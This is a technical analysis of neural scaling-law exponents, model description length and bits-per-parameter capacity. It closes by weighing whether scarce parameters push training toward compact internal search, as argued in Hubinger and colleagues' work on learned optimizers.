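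Regression models lead to almost the same sum. A linear regression model predicts by adding up fixed features, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. The features' variation across the data can be split into independent directions, ordered from most variation to least, and the amounts of variation are called the spectrum. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the i-th amount is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), the loss of a model with N parameters and plenty of data falls as N^(−α). Roughly, the model captures the N directions with the most variation, and its loss is the sum of the variation in the rest. The paper's theory gives the data term the same exponent, which fits the refit's exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 better than the skills theory does.

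The regression models have fixed features, whereas language models learn their own during training, including grammatical and semantic ones. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, therefore consider theories with fixed features a limited guide to language models. They predict the data exponent, with no adjustable constants, from two measurable properties of text: how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. Their prediction matched the results of training small transformers on children's stories and Wikipedia, but it doesn't cover the parameter exponent.

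Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, does derive a parameter exponent, by a spectral argument. It starts from a dependency kernel, a table of how much each position in a text depends on each other position, averaged over the tasks in the training data. The kernel breaks down into independent patterns, ordered from strong to weak, and the strength of the k-th pattern falls as 1/k^ν. The model's predictions rely on the patterns to different degrees, and the k-th pattern's share falls as 1/k^μ. The exponent then follows from how many patterns the model can afford:

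1. Weak patterns cost more to represent, and the cost of the k-th is proportional to k^ν.
2. The first M patterns together therefore cost an amount proportional to M^(ν+1).
3. A model with N parameters has a budget proportional to N^(1/c), where c describes how efficiently the architecture uses its parameters, so M is proportional to N^(1/(c(ν+1))).
4. The patterns it leaves out contribute a loss proportional to M^(−(μ−1)), which gives α = (μ − 1)/(c(ν + 1)).

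The data exponent in this theory is (μ − 1)/ν, so α/β = ν/(c(ν + 1)). Majumdar compares this with the refit's ratio of about 0.95 and finds it consistent with c close to 1 and a "moderately large" ν. With c = 1, that ratio gives a ν of about 19, which would make the second pattern more than 500,000 times weaker than the first. That seems implausible for something as varied as text. The ratio is also too uncertain to test the theory. An error of 0.02 in each exponent allows a ν of about 7, and Hoffmann's unrounded constants give a ratio of 1.19, which requires c below 1.

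The derivation also replaces the sum in the Chinchilla formula with a maximum, so the larger of the parameter and data terms sets the loss. For a model whose data term is much larger, such as Gopher, more parameters would then give almost no improvement, whereas the Chinchilla formula predicts a gain of 0.011 nats.

### Interference and noise

In the skills and spectrum theories, a small model leaves things out. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied the possibility that it keeps everything but mixes things together. A language model represents a feature such as "this is a verb" as a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the network's width. There are far more tokens and concepts than dimensions, so a model can either drop some features or let their directions overlap. Researchers call this overlap superposition.

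Researchers trained a small network to compress a list of features into a space with m dimensions and then reconstruct the list. A few features were common and most were rare. The researchers controlled how much the features overlapped in that space by changing the weight decay, a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero.

With strong weight decay, the network represented only the most common features, each in its own direction. The loss was the total frequency of the features left out, as in the skills theory, and it followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. If the i-th feature's frequency fell as 1/i^s, with s above 1, the loss fell approximately as m^(−(s−1)).

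With weak or negative weight decay, the network represented all the features, and the loss came from interference, where one active feature also slightly activates others. The loss then fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns, because when a space with m dimensions holds many more than m directions, the largest squared overlap between any two of them is at least about 1/m. For 50,000 directions, this minimum is 0.00098 in a space with 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in one with 2,000. The exponent rose above 1 only when a few features were much more common than the rest.

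Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models are in this strong-overlap state and match the 1/m prediction, and that the Chinchilla law also agrees with it. Their prediction is about width, so the exponent for parameters depends on whether the number of layers grows with the width. If the number of layers is fixed, parameters grow roughly as the square of the width once the embeddings are a small share of the total, and α would be 1/2. If the number of layers grows in proportion to the width, parameters grow as the cube of the width, and α would be 1/3, close to the refit's 0.348.

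Barkeshli's small two-layer transformers don't fit this well. Embeddings made up most of their parameters, so a 32-fold increase in width raised the total only about 60-fold. If loss were proportional to 1/m, the parameter exponent would have been about 0.85, but the measured exponent was 0.354 under standard parameterization. Two layers may be too few, so that most of the loss came from something other than overlapping features. The theory covers only how well a model represents its features, and the network that Liu's team trained had no transformer layers.

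A model's loss can also fall as it gets wider even when it isn't short of parameters. Training starts from random parameter values, so two networks of the same size trained on the same data make slightly different predictions, and this variation adds to the average loss. Bahri and colleagues call a network variance-limited when widening it lowers the loss by reducing this variation, and resolution-limited when adding parameters lowers the loss by letting it divide the data more finely. The variance-limited part of the loss falls as 1/width, which gives a parameter exponent of 1/2 for a deep network of fixed depth. The variance-limited case arises when a network has many more parameters than training examples, so that the amount of data limits its performance.

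The two effects can occur in the same model. According to *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), the scarce resource in a linear regression always has an exponent that depends on the data, and the plentiful one has an exponent of 1, so the exponents would show which resource was scarce. For language models, the refit gives about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. Neither is close to 1, so this rule can't identify the scarce resource.

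### Matching the measured exponent

The table shows what each theory would need in order to produce an exponent of about 0.35.

| Explanation | Parameter exponent | What would give 0.35 | What a small model lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | 4/d or more | 11 or 12 dimensions, or more if the task is simple | Fine distinctions between similar inputs |
| Discrete skills | Steepness of skill frequencies, minus 1 | Frequencies falling as 1/k^1.35 | The rarest skills |
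| Regression spectrum | Steepness of the spectrum, minus 1 | Variation falling as 1/i^1.35 | The weakest directions in the data |
| Dependency kernel | (μ − 1)/(c(ν + 1)) | Many combinations, such as c = 1, ν = 19, μ = 8 | The weakest patterns of dependence |
| Overlapping features | 1/2 at fixed depth, 1/3 if depth grows with width | Depth growing with width | Room to keep features apart |
| Random variation | 1/2 at fixed depth | Nothing at fixed depth | Consistency between training runs |

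Each of the first four theories has at least one quantity that can be adjusted to match almost any exponent, and nobody has measured these quantities in text precisely enough to rule out any of the four. The overlap theory is easier to test because it predicts a fixed exponent for width. A scaling study that recorded width and depth separately could check this prediction, but most report only the total number of parameters.

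Several of these mechanisms could also operate in the same model. The parameter term would then be a sum of power laws, and a fit with a single exponent would give a value between their exponents that matched none of them.

### Random graphs and simplified text

Most of these theories derive a power law in the loss from a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must have one, using a task far simpler than language. They made a random graph by drawing 53,292 lines between randomly chosen pairs of 8,192 points, so that each point had about 13 neighbours on average. They generated sequences by starting at a point and repeatedly moving to a random neighbour. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next point in each sequence, with each point as a token.

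The best prediction depends only on the current point and gives each of its neighbours the same probability. Neither the graph nor the sequences contain a power law. Barkeshli's team describe the task as essentially learning a table of probabilities, which a simple program could do by counting how often each point follows each other point.

They then moved towards real language in steps. They first generated sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, using a table of about 33 million word pairs taken from educational web text. Next they used text generated by a one-layer transformer and then by a two-layer transformer, both trained on the web text, and finally the web text itself.

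For each kind of data, they trained transformers of different widths on datasets of different sizes. At each dataset size they fitted a floor plus a power law in N, and compared it with a floor plus an exponential curve. The table averages the results over dataset sizes. Every row except the last uses μP.

| Training data | Mean α | Standard deviation of α | Squared error of exponential fit ÷ power-law fit |
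|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, about 1,000 points | 0.67 | 0.13 | 8 |
| Random graph, 8,192 points | 1.03 | 0.13 | 7 |
| Word pairs | 0.98 | 0.10 | 56 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.06 | 22 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.09 | 11 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.13 | 15 |
| Web text, standard parameterization | 0.35 | 0.06 | 11 |

The power law fitted much better than the exponential curve in every case, including the graph with no power law in it. The result was clearest for word pairs, where the whole task was to learn a table.

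This experiment is the best reason not to read a parameter term as evidence about a model's algorithm. Each connection in a random graph is drawn independently, so no general rule predicts them, and a network can do no better than store which points are connected. The loss still fell toward a floor as a power law in N, as it does for language, so pure lookup can produce the same kind of parameter term.

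The random-graph networks may not have been short of capacity either. Listing all 53,292 lines takes about 570,000 bits, and the study's narrowest networks, of width 128, would have had over a million embedding parameters for this vocabulary. Barkeshli and colleagues think these random walks are probably too simple for architectural capacity to limit the loss. The word-pair table has 33 million entries and a network of width 128 has only about 7 million parameters, although similar words could share some of the storage. The two tasks have nearly the same exponent, around 1, even though the list of lines fits easily and the word-pair table may not.

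A low exponent is weak evidence that a model is learning something richer than a table, even though the exponent falls as the data gets more complex, from about 1 for tables to 0.5 or less for language. The graph with 1,000 points has an exponent of 0.67, much closer to the generated text's than to the larger graph's, although the task is the same for both graphs. Text from a two-layer transformer and text written by people gave the same exponent of 0.50, although human text must contain structure that a two-layer transformer can't reproduce. Changing the parameterization shifted the exponent for web text by 0.15.

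The fits are also fragile. Barkeshli's team found that the constants depended on which range of sizes they included, and that the random-graph results needed a careful search over learning rates. They tried 14 learning rates for each setting, with three random starts each, and kept the best result. Their largest networks were small by current standards. They suggest that power laws might develop inside a network during training even when the data has none, in which case a version of the spectrum theory could still hold, but they haven't tested this.

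### Whether a small model compresses or leaves things out

The argument from scarcity to search needs small models to replace stored cases with shorter procedures. None of the theories derives this response.

In the skills, spectrum and dependency-kernel theories, a small model leaves out rare or weak material. In the skills theory, a model with half the parameters has the more common half of the larger model's skills and lacks the rest. Some skills may be algorithms, and Michaud and colleagues note that memorization becomes a very inefficient way to add large numbers. But the derivation assigns every skill the same number of parameters, so it cannot represent one procedure replacing a thousand stored facts.

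Superposition compresses in the sense that it fits more features into a space than the space has dimensions. Each feature keeps its own direction, but the features interfere with each other. This is more like printing a phone book in smaller type than finding a rule that generates the numbers. Similarly, in the manifold theory, the small model covers everything at a coarser resolution.

In the manifold theory, the exponent can also depend on whether the network finds general structure. Sharma and Kaplan trained networks on functions that were sums of separate parts, such as one with three inputs and one with six. The dimension they measured for the whole function was close to the sum of the parts' dimensions, but the exponent depended only on the part with the most dimensions, as though the networks had learned the parts separately. A network that finds useful structure therefore has a larger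 exponent than one that doesn't. In this theory, a low exponent is at most evidence that the network has a complicated function to learn and hasn't found a way to break it into simpler parts.

Weight decay is a form of regularization that is supposed to push models towards compact solutions. When Liu and colleagues trained a network with strong weight decay, it dropped rare features. Networks of the same width that kept all the features, with interference, had lower losses. A penalty on parameters can therefore lead a network to do less instead of finding a shorter method. The task had no general rule that could have replaced the features, so the experiments don't show what would happen if one were available.

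The loss on individual tokens shows more directly what a larger language model gains. If small models lacked rare skills, the loss on a token that needed one skill should drop suddenly at some size and stay low. Michaud and colleagues found tokens like this in the Pythia models, but for most tokens the loss improved at several sizes. They suggest this is because most predictions draw on many skills at once, but acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Interference would also produce gradual improvement, since every feature becomes a little clearer as the model gets wider. Tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits made up most of the average loss, so most of the remaining gains for larger models are on tokens they predict badly.

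## Comparing the loss saved by a parameter with what a parameter can store

Doubling Chinchilla's parameters would add 70 billion parameters and lower its loss by 0.0175 nats per token. It is hard to judge whether that reduction justifies the extra parameters without measuring both in the same unit. Description length, the number of bits needed to write something down, makes this possible.

### The cost of writing down a model and its data

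Suppose someone wants to send a training corpus to a colleague in as few bits as possible. She can send a language model first, and then the corpus, encoded with the model's help. Her colleague runs the same model to decode it. Statisticians call the total a two-part description length:

total bits = bits for the parameters + bits for the corpus, given the model

Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, uses about −log₂ p bits for a token that the model gave probability p. The second part is therefore the model's loss, converted to bits, times the number of tokens. For this reason, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) treats training a language model as equivalent to learning to compress text. It adds that the total should strictly include the bits for the parameters, because nobody can decode the text without them.

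A larger model takes more bits to store but can encode the text in fewer bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) reports the combined size of the model and the compressed text for small transformers trained on 100 million bytes of Wikipedia, at 16 bits per parameter. The combined size fell as the models grew, until the added parameters took up more space than they saved. The best model size was larger for larger datasets.

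These are the two parts for four of the models in the earlier tables, calculated with the refit's constants and 16 bits per parameter.

| Model | Parameters (trillion bits) | Corpus, given the model (trillion bits) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.8 | 0.87 |
| Chinchilla | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.1 | 42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.13 | 44 |

Storing GPT-3's parameters takes three times as many bits as storing its whole training corpus compressed using GPT-3. For Llama 3 8B, the parameters account for 0.3% of the combined size of the parameters and the compressed corpus.

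### What one more parameter saves

The formula puts the corpus part at D × (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) nats. Adding a parameter while keeping the text the same changes only the middle term:

1. The parameter term contributes D × A/N^α nats over the whole corpus.
2. The slope of that quantity in N is −α × D × A/N^(α+1).
3. One more parameter therefore saves α × (A/N^α) × (D/N) nats.

For Llama 3 8B, the saving is 0.3478 × 0.173 × 1,875 = 113 nats, or about 160 bits.

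| Model | Saving from one more parameter (bits) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.05 |
| Chinchilla | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 160 |

Llama 3 8B's parameter term is only three times GPT-3's, but the loss saved by an extra parameter is about 3,000 times as large. Most of the difference comes from D/N, the number of training tokens per parameter, which is over a thousand times as large for Llama 3 8B.

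These figures are illustrative. They combine a fitted law with a principle from statistics, and Besiroglu's team did not use their constants this way. GPT-3's size and Llama 3's token count are also far outside the range of the fit. The figures also depend on the law's additive form. Under Farseer, the law from Li's team, heavily trained models would save more loss per parameter relative to lightly trained ones.

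The calculation also applies the loss at the end of training to the whole corpus. Another way to send the corpus avoids sending the parameters. The sender and her colleague start with identical untrained networks. She encodes each batch with the network as it stands, and then both of them train on that batch. The bits she sends are the sum of the losses along the training run, including the very high losses at the start. If the Chinchilla formula held at every point in the run, an extra parameter would save the same amount under this scheme, because the parameter term doesn't depend on D. But Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to the final losses of separate runs, and the loss partway through a long run need not match the final loss of a short one. Because this scheme sends no parameters, it also gives no number of bits per parameter to compare the saving with.

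The most serious weakness for the argument about scarcity is that training doesn't minimise the two-part total. A developer fixes N before training, and gradient descent then lowers the loss, sometimes with mild weight decay but with no penalty on the number of bits used. A saving of 160 bits per parameter means that someone minimising the total would want a bigger model, but it doesn't show that training pushes the existing parameters towards a more compact solution.

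### How many bits a parameter can hold

A parameter takes up sixteen bits on disk but may hold much less information than that. Researchers have measured how much it can hold by training models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, until the models can't memorize any more.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up biographies for as many as 20 million people. Each person had a randomly drawn birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and a working city determined by the employer. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns, so one person's details carry about 48 bits. They wrote these details in English using 50 sentence templates for each attribute, and trained models from scratch only on this text. They then used how well a model had learned the facts to calculate the minimum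 number of bits it stored, and divided that by its number of parameters.

GPT-2-style models stored about 2 bits per parameter across many sizes, depths and widths, so storing the information about one person took roughly 25 parameters. The researchers estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

Models needed to see each fact 1,000 times to store 2 bits per parameter, and they stored 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce storage, even in models already at capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Dense models stored only 1.3 times as much as mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts and the same total size, although the mixture-of-experts models used just 8.8% of their parameters for each token. This supports using the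 total parameter count, rather than the active count, to estimate how much a model such as Kimi K2 can store.

Models learn facts much less efficiently from ordinary training text than from these biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less of the useful material. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced this gap to a factor of two.

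*How much do language models memorize?* reports a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, by a different method. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. If a trained model can encode a string in 100 bits, it has memorized the other 604. As the researchers added strings, the total memorized bits rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity.

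The average was 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers, with individual models between 2.86 and 3.94. Training with 32-bit numbers raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra precision went unused. The researchers describe their estimates as lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the strings.

Two studies from 2026 used similar tests and got lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter for a family of small transformers that had to memorize random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, an adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter. This is also a lower bound, partly because the runs were short and partly because the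 method counts a string only if the model can encode it in fewer than 704 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tries to estimate the size of undisclosed models from the facts they know, takes 2 to 4 bits as the range established by the two larger studies.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) question whether storage grows in proportion to parameters. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts made of a subject, a relation and an object. For 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the narrowest network that could answer every question correctly, tuning the training settings each time and allowing up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The width needed grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts, and their statistical test rejected a power law. They think earlier teams found a proportional relationship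 because those teams trained too briefly and tuned too little.

Their result conflicts with the others less than it seems, because they count the embedding table separately. Random facts contain at least a fixed number of bits each. The parameters outside the table grew only as the square of the logarithm of the number of facts, so beyond some point they can't hold that many bits at any fixed precision. The embedding table has a row for every entity and relation and grows with the dataset, so it has to hold the rest. The same counting applies to a theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato, which Basareh's team cite, that close to √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts. A million arbitrary yes-or-no answers contain a million bits, so a thousand parameters could store them only by holding a thousand bits each.

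The criticism that training was short and tuning was light is harder to answer. In Allen-Zhu and Li's own results, storage doubles between 100 and 1,000 exposures, and a parameter may hold more than 2 to 4 bits with better training.

### Which models are short of parameters

If a parameter costs c nats to write down, the two-part total is smallest at the size where one more parameter saves exactly c:

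α × (A/N^α) × (D/N) = c, which gives N^(1+α) = αAD/c

The table shows this best size for three training corpora and three values for the number of bits per parameter. The values are the two main estimates of what a parameter holds and the 16 bits it takes up on disk.

| Training tokens | Model trained on that many | Best size at 2 bits | Best size at 3.6 bits | Best size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
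| 0.3 trillion | GPT-3 (175 billion) | 11 billion | 7 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 1.4 trillion | Chinchilla (70 billion) | 36 billion | 23 billion | 8 billion |
| 15 trillion | Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion) | 210 billion | 135 billion | 45 billion |

By this criterion, Llama 3 8B has too few parameters and GPT-3 has far too many at every assumed storage capacity per parameter, although both have a positive parameter term. Small errors in the fit would not change either result, because the estimated saving per parameter would have to be wrong by a factor of about 40 to bring GPT-3's up to 2 bits or Llama 3 8B's down to 3.6. Llama 3 70B is too small if a parameter can store 2 or 3.6 bits, and too large if it can store 16.

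Chinchilla has more parameters than it would under this criterion, even though its split between parameters and tokens is almost exactly compute-optimal under the refit. The compute-optimal rule accounts for the training compute a parameter uses but not the bits needed to write it down. At 20 tokens per parameter, one more parameter saves over 2 bits only in models smaller than about 5 billion parameters.

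A parameter that holds 2 bits can save 160 because a model can use what it stores more than once. A stored bit about where a famous novelist was born saves about one bit each time the text mentions her birthplace. If an extra parameter in Llama 3 8B held 2 bits, each of them would have to be useful about 80 times in 15 trillion tokens. Something general could be reused that often, and so could an ordinary fact that many web pages repeat. In GPT-3, each extra bit of storage would be useful 0.025 times on average, so most of the extra storage would hold nothing that helped with the training text.

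### Compressing trained models

A more direct way to look for spare capacity is to compress a trained model's parameters and measure how much the loss rises. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connected this kind of test to description length in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*.

In classical statistics, describing the parameters of a model takes about (d/2) × log n bits, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of independent samples the model was fitted to. If every token in Chinchilla's corpus counted as an independent sample, that would be about 20 bits per parameter. The classical result assumes that different parameter settings always give different predictions. In a neural network, many settings give the same predictions, and describing any one of them is enough, which takes fewer bits. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models of this kind, replaces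 d/2 with a smaller number λ, the learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the region of good settings shrinks as the permitted error gets smaller. Urdshals's team proved that a two-part code exists whose length exceeds the entropy of the data by about λ × log n.

If Chinchilla's complexity penalty were as low as 2 bits per parameter, λ would have to be about 5% of d, compared with 50% in the classical case.

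Nobody can calculate λ for a large transformer, so the team estimated it by making small random changes to the trained parameters and measuring the average rise in loss. They then took Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and rounded the parameters to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over a wide range of training checkpoints, the number of values a model needed rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² of 0.98 or more), though the team warn that their estimates of λ depend on the settings of the estimation method and may be biased. Other kinds of compression gave less consistent results. When they simplified the weight matrices instead, the largest model stopped following the pattern late in training.

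Both λ and the number of values needed rose during training, so a model of a given size became harder to compress the longer it trained. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) bases the conclusion in its title on checkpoints of six Pythia models, rounded to 2, 3 and 4 bits.

Compressibility therefore doesn't track the fitted parameter term, which depends only on N and stays the same throughout a run. It moves in the same direction as the saving per parameter, which grows with D/N, but Urdshals's team did not compare their measurements with a scaling law. The comparison would be awkward because their theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data exactly, and a model that could do that would have a parameter term of zero. Their loss threshold, a rise of 0.5, is also large. It exceeds the refit's whole parameter term for a model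 with 1 billion parameters, 0.357 nats, so a model could lose everything it gained from its size and stay within the threshold. They did get similar-looking curves with other thresholds.

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) studies compression in a network's activations, the vectors it computes as it reads a text, rather than in its parameters. The paper estimates how much these vectors reveal about the text the model has read and how much about the text that comes next. If a model kept only what it needed for prediction, the ratio of the second quantity to the first would be close to 1.

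During training, the OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters first gained information about the next text. They then slowly discarded information about the input, and the ratio moved towards 1. The 1-billion-parameter model also gained information about the next text at first, but it did not go through the second phase, and it drifted slowly away from the ideal ratio. Across 47 openly available models, those with a higher ratio tended to score better on six benchmarks (a correlation of 0.52).

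The smallest of the three models has the largest parameter term, but it compressed what it represents the least. If a shortage of parameters forced models to compress, it should have compressed the most. Conklin's team suggest that a model may need a certain number of parameters before it can compress well. Three sizes can't establish a threshold, and the measurements used 10,000 samples of web text and contexts of at most four tokens. They also don't measure how many bits it would take to write the parameters down, so they can't be added to a two-part total or compared directly with A/N^α.

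### The dispute over wasted capacity

Participants in an internet forum discussion disagreed about whether large trained networks have unused capacity. One argued that extra parameters mostly give training more chances to find a simple solution. He relied on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a trained network contains a much smaller network that performs as well as the whole. On this view, a large network can do better than a small one even though its solution would fit in the small one.

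A critic replied that, if this were right, developers could shrink well-trained language models enormously, and larger models by a larger fraction, but that in the critic's experience they can't. The first participant then cited a study of image classifiers whose effective number of dimensions fell as they grew, and another that found larger models more compressible. The critic objected that the first study covered only about 100 of the largest curvature values for networks with 100,000 to 1.6 million parameters, too few to support its claim. The second study, the critic said, used language models that predicted text much worse than ordinary ones. The critic argued that a network that learns a useful general method with some of its parameters will use the rest to learn the next one, and can always use whatever is left to memorize more text.

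Spare capacity might be spread across the whole network, so that deleting individual weights would miss it, but researchers have also tried removing the combinations of weights that affect the loss least.

Wang, Luo and colleagues give the first side some theoretical support in *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws*. They prove that a very broad class of functions built from d interchangeable parts, such as the neurons in a layer, can be approximated with a number of parts that grows only as a power of log d, with an error that vanishes as d grows. At real sizes, though, the error could still exceed a few hundredths of a nat, which is the scale of the gains in the earlier tables. Compression also can't keep everything in a network that is full of random facts. If such a network stores 2 bits per parameter, any shorter description has to drop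 some of the facts, though each one may be too rare to affect the average loss much.

The measurements suggest that each side could be right about some models. Allen-Zhu and Li's full models lost about two-thirds of their facts when rounded to 4 bits, as the critic would expect. GPT-3 is a better candidate for wasted capacity, because by the refit an extra parameter would have saved only a twentieth of a bit. The Pythia checkpoints give the cleanest comparison, since the early ones were easier to compress than later ones with the same number of parameters.

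## Judging the step from scarce parameters to compression and search

By the bit count, a small, heavily trained model such as Llama 3 8B could make good use of more parameters. This does not establish that training responds by replacing stored cases with a general procedure, or that the procedure is a search. The argument that this might happen comes mainly from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), who did not use a scaling law.

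### Why a compact policy might be an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues start from the premises that training algorithms tend to select low-complexity policies and that a search can take less space than the answers it produces. They expect search to save the most space where cases differ in detail but share a high-level structure. Chess, Go and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, yet one strategy, a tree search guided by rules of thumb, plays well in all of them. The advantage disappears in tic-tac-toe, which a few simple rules play perfectly, and in a classifier trained on random noise, which has no structure to compress.

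They name three sources of the bias towards simple policies: explicit penalties such as weight decay, the limited size of the model, and the tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions to their training data even without a penalty. Only the limit on size relates to the parameter term.

Scarce parameters can also make search less likely. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a larger model can represent a wider range of algorithms, so training is more likely to find one that is an optimizer. A small network is under more pressure to compress but may not have enough parameters to implement a search.

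Gradient descent also has to be able to find the search algorithm. It changes the parameters in small steps that mostly have to improve performance, and Hubinger and colleagues think a large part of the algorithm might have to be in place before it helps.

They have a second argument for search, based on varied environments, and it doesn't involve parameters at all. Suppose that an environment contains m kinds of situation and each needs a different policy. Training has a total optimization power of P bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. It can spend f(x) bits on building a learned optimizer that contributes x bits of its own in every situation, and spread the rest over the m situations. Each situation then gets

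(P − f(x))/m + x

This is largest where the slope of f equals m, so more varied environments justify putting more into the learned optimizer. The table uses a made-up cost function, f(x) = x², and P = 10,000.

| Kinds of situation | Best x | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

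Search hardly matters if training covers ten situations, but with a thousand, training should put all its effort into the optimizer inside the model. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. If it is roughly right, varied training data favours search in a model of any size, and the size of the parameter term would not indicate whether training favours search.

### Putting a size on the pressure

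For the bias that comes from limited size, the fits can help by estimating how much a compact procedure would be worth. Suppose that the procedure handles a set of cases with n fewer parameters than storing them took, and that training uses the freed parameters for other text. The loss on that text should fall by about as much as it would if the model had n more parameters:

gain ≈ α × (A/N^α) × n/N

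With the refit's constants, a procedure that frees 80 million parameters would have these gains:

| Model | Fall in loss elsewhere (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0006 |
| Chinchilla | 0.00003 |
| GPT-3 | 0.00001 |

The same procedure is worth about 60 times as much in Llama 3 8B as in GPT-3. It could be a little less accurate than the stored cases and still lower the total loss. If the cases make up one token in a hundred, Llama 3 8B's loss on each of those tokens could rise by up to 0.06 nats without increasing the total loss.

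This version of the argument relies only on the slope of the parameter term, which is the part that scaling experiments measure best, and not on the claim that a positive term proves a shortage. But it assumes that freed parameters are as useful as new ones. The fit describes larger models trained from scratch, with the extra parameters spread through every layer, and parameters freed in one part of a trained network may be harder to reuse. The calculation also assumes that the compact procedure exists and that training can find it.

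### Refilled space and dropped cases

Training puts the parameters that compression frees to other uses, so a model's parameter term stays positive however well the model has compressed its cases. In the skills theory of Michaud and colleagues, halving the parameters that each skill takes has the same effect as doubling the parameter count N. This would lower Chinchilla's parameter term from 0.081 to 0.064 nats. A fit would show the change as a smaller coefficient A, which better-tuned training can also produce.

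That is a good reason not to use the term to detect compression, but the pressure to compress remains. If the freed parameters stayed idle, the compact procedure would not lower the loss, and gradient descent would not favor it. The loss falls because training refills the freed parameters, and since the term is still positive afterwards, the next compact procedure would lower the loss too.

The objection that a model short of space can simply drop its rarest cases is harder to answer. Suppose Llama 3 8B could either cover a set of cases with a rule that takes a million parameters, or drop the cases and use those parameters elsewhere. By the formula above, using them elsewhere would lower the loss by about 0.0000075 nats per token. If the right answer saves 1 nat each time one of the cases comes up, the rule lowers the loss more when the cases come up more than once in 133,000 tokens. If they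 are rarer than that, dropping them gives a lower loss.

So a rule should be better than a list for common material with a real pattern. The same calculation for GPT-3 gives a threshold of once in 8.5 million tokens, because a million parameters help it much less. A shortage of parameters therefore favors rules over long lists, but it also makes rules for rare material harder to justify.

A model can also drop cases and find a rule at the same time. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied models trained on sequences from random chains, each of which sets the probability that one symbol follows another. With more than about 256 chains, the model could memorize only some of them. For the rest, it had a general method of working out the chain from the sequence it was given. A linear extrapolation suggested that it would memorize none beyond about 5,000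 chains.

### What a search costs in weights and computation

A program can search by running the same few lines of code a million times, but a basic feedforward network uses each weight only once per input. A search with 20 sequential steps therefore needs 20 copies of the circuit for one step, in successive layers. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, but it does so in parallel, so the result of one step still has to go to a later layer with its own weights. Gradient descent also has to find a working version of the circuit in each of those layers separately.

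Storing a separate copy of a search step for each time it runs takes more parameters, but the search can still be smaller than a lookup table. If one step takes 5 million parameters, 20 copies take 100 million. Allen-Zhu and Li's models used about 25 parameters to store one person's details. At that rate, a lookup table with more than 4 million entries would take more space than the search. If the network could reuse one copy, the threshold would be 200,000 entries. Some newer designs pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Ordinary language models can also reuse their weights by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a system able to save and recall intermediate results is more likely to contain an optimizer. If a language model does this by writing, though, some of the search would be in its output.

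Search also uses computation when the model runs, and a forum essay argues for this reason that gradient descent will not select for internal search. The essay points out that a short program can be extremely slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is about the shortest sorting program there is. The compression argument favours short programs regardless of running time, whereas gradient descent adjusts a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of memory. Any computation the network uses to compare candidates can't be used to produce a better direct answer. Hubinger and colleagues agree that a penalty on running time would disfavour optimizers, and they conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never an optimizer.

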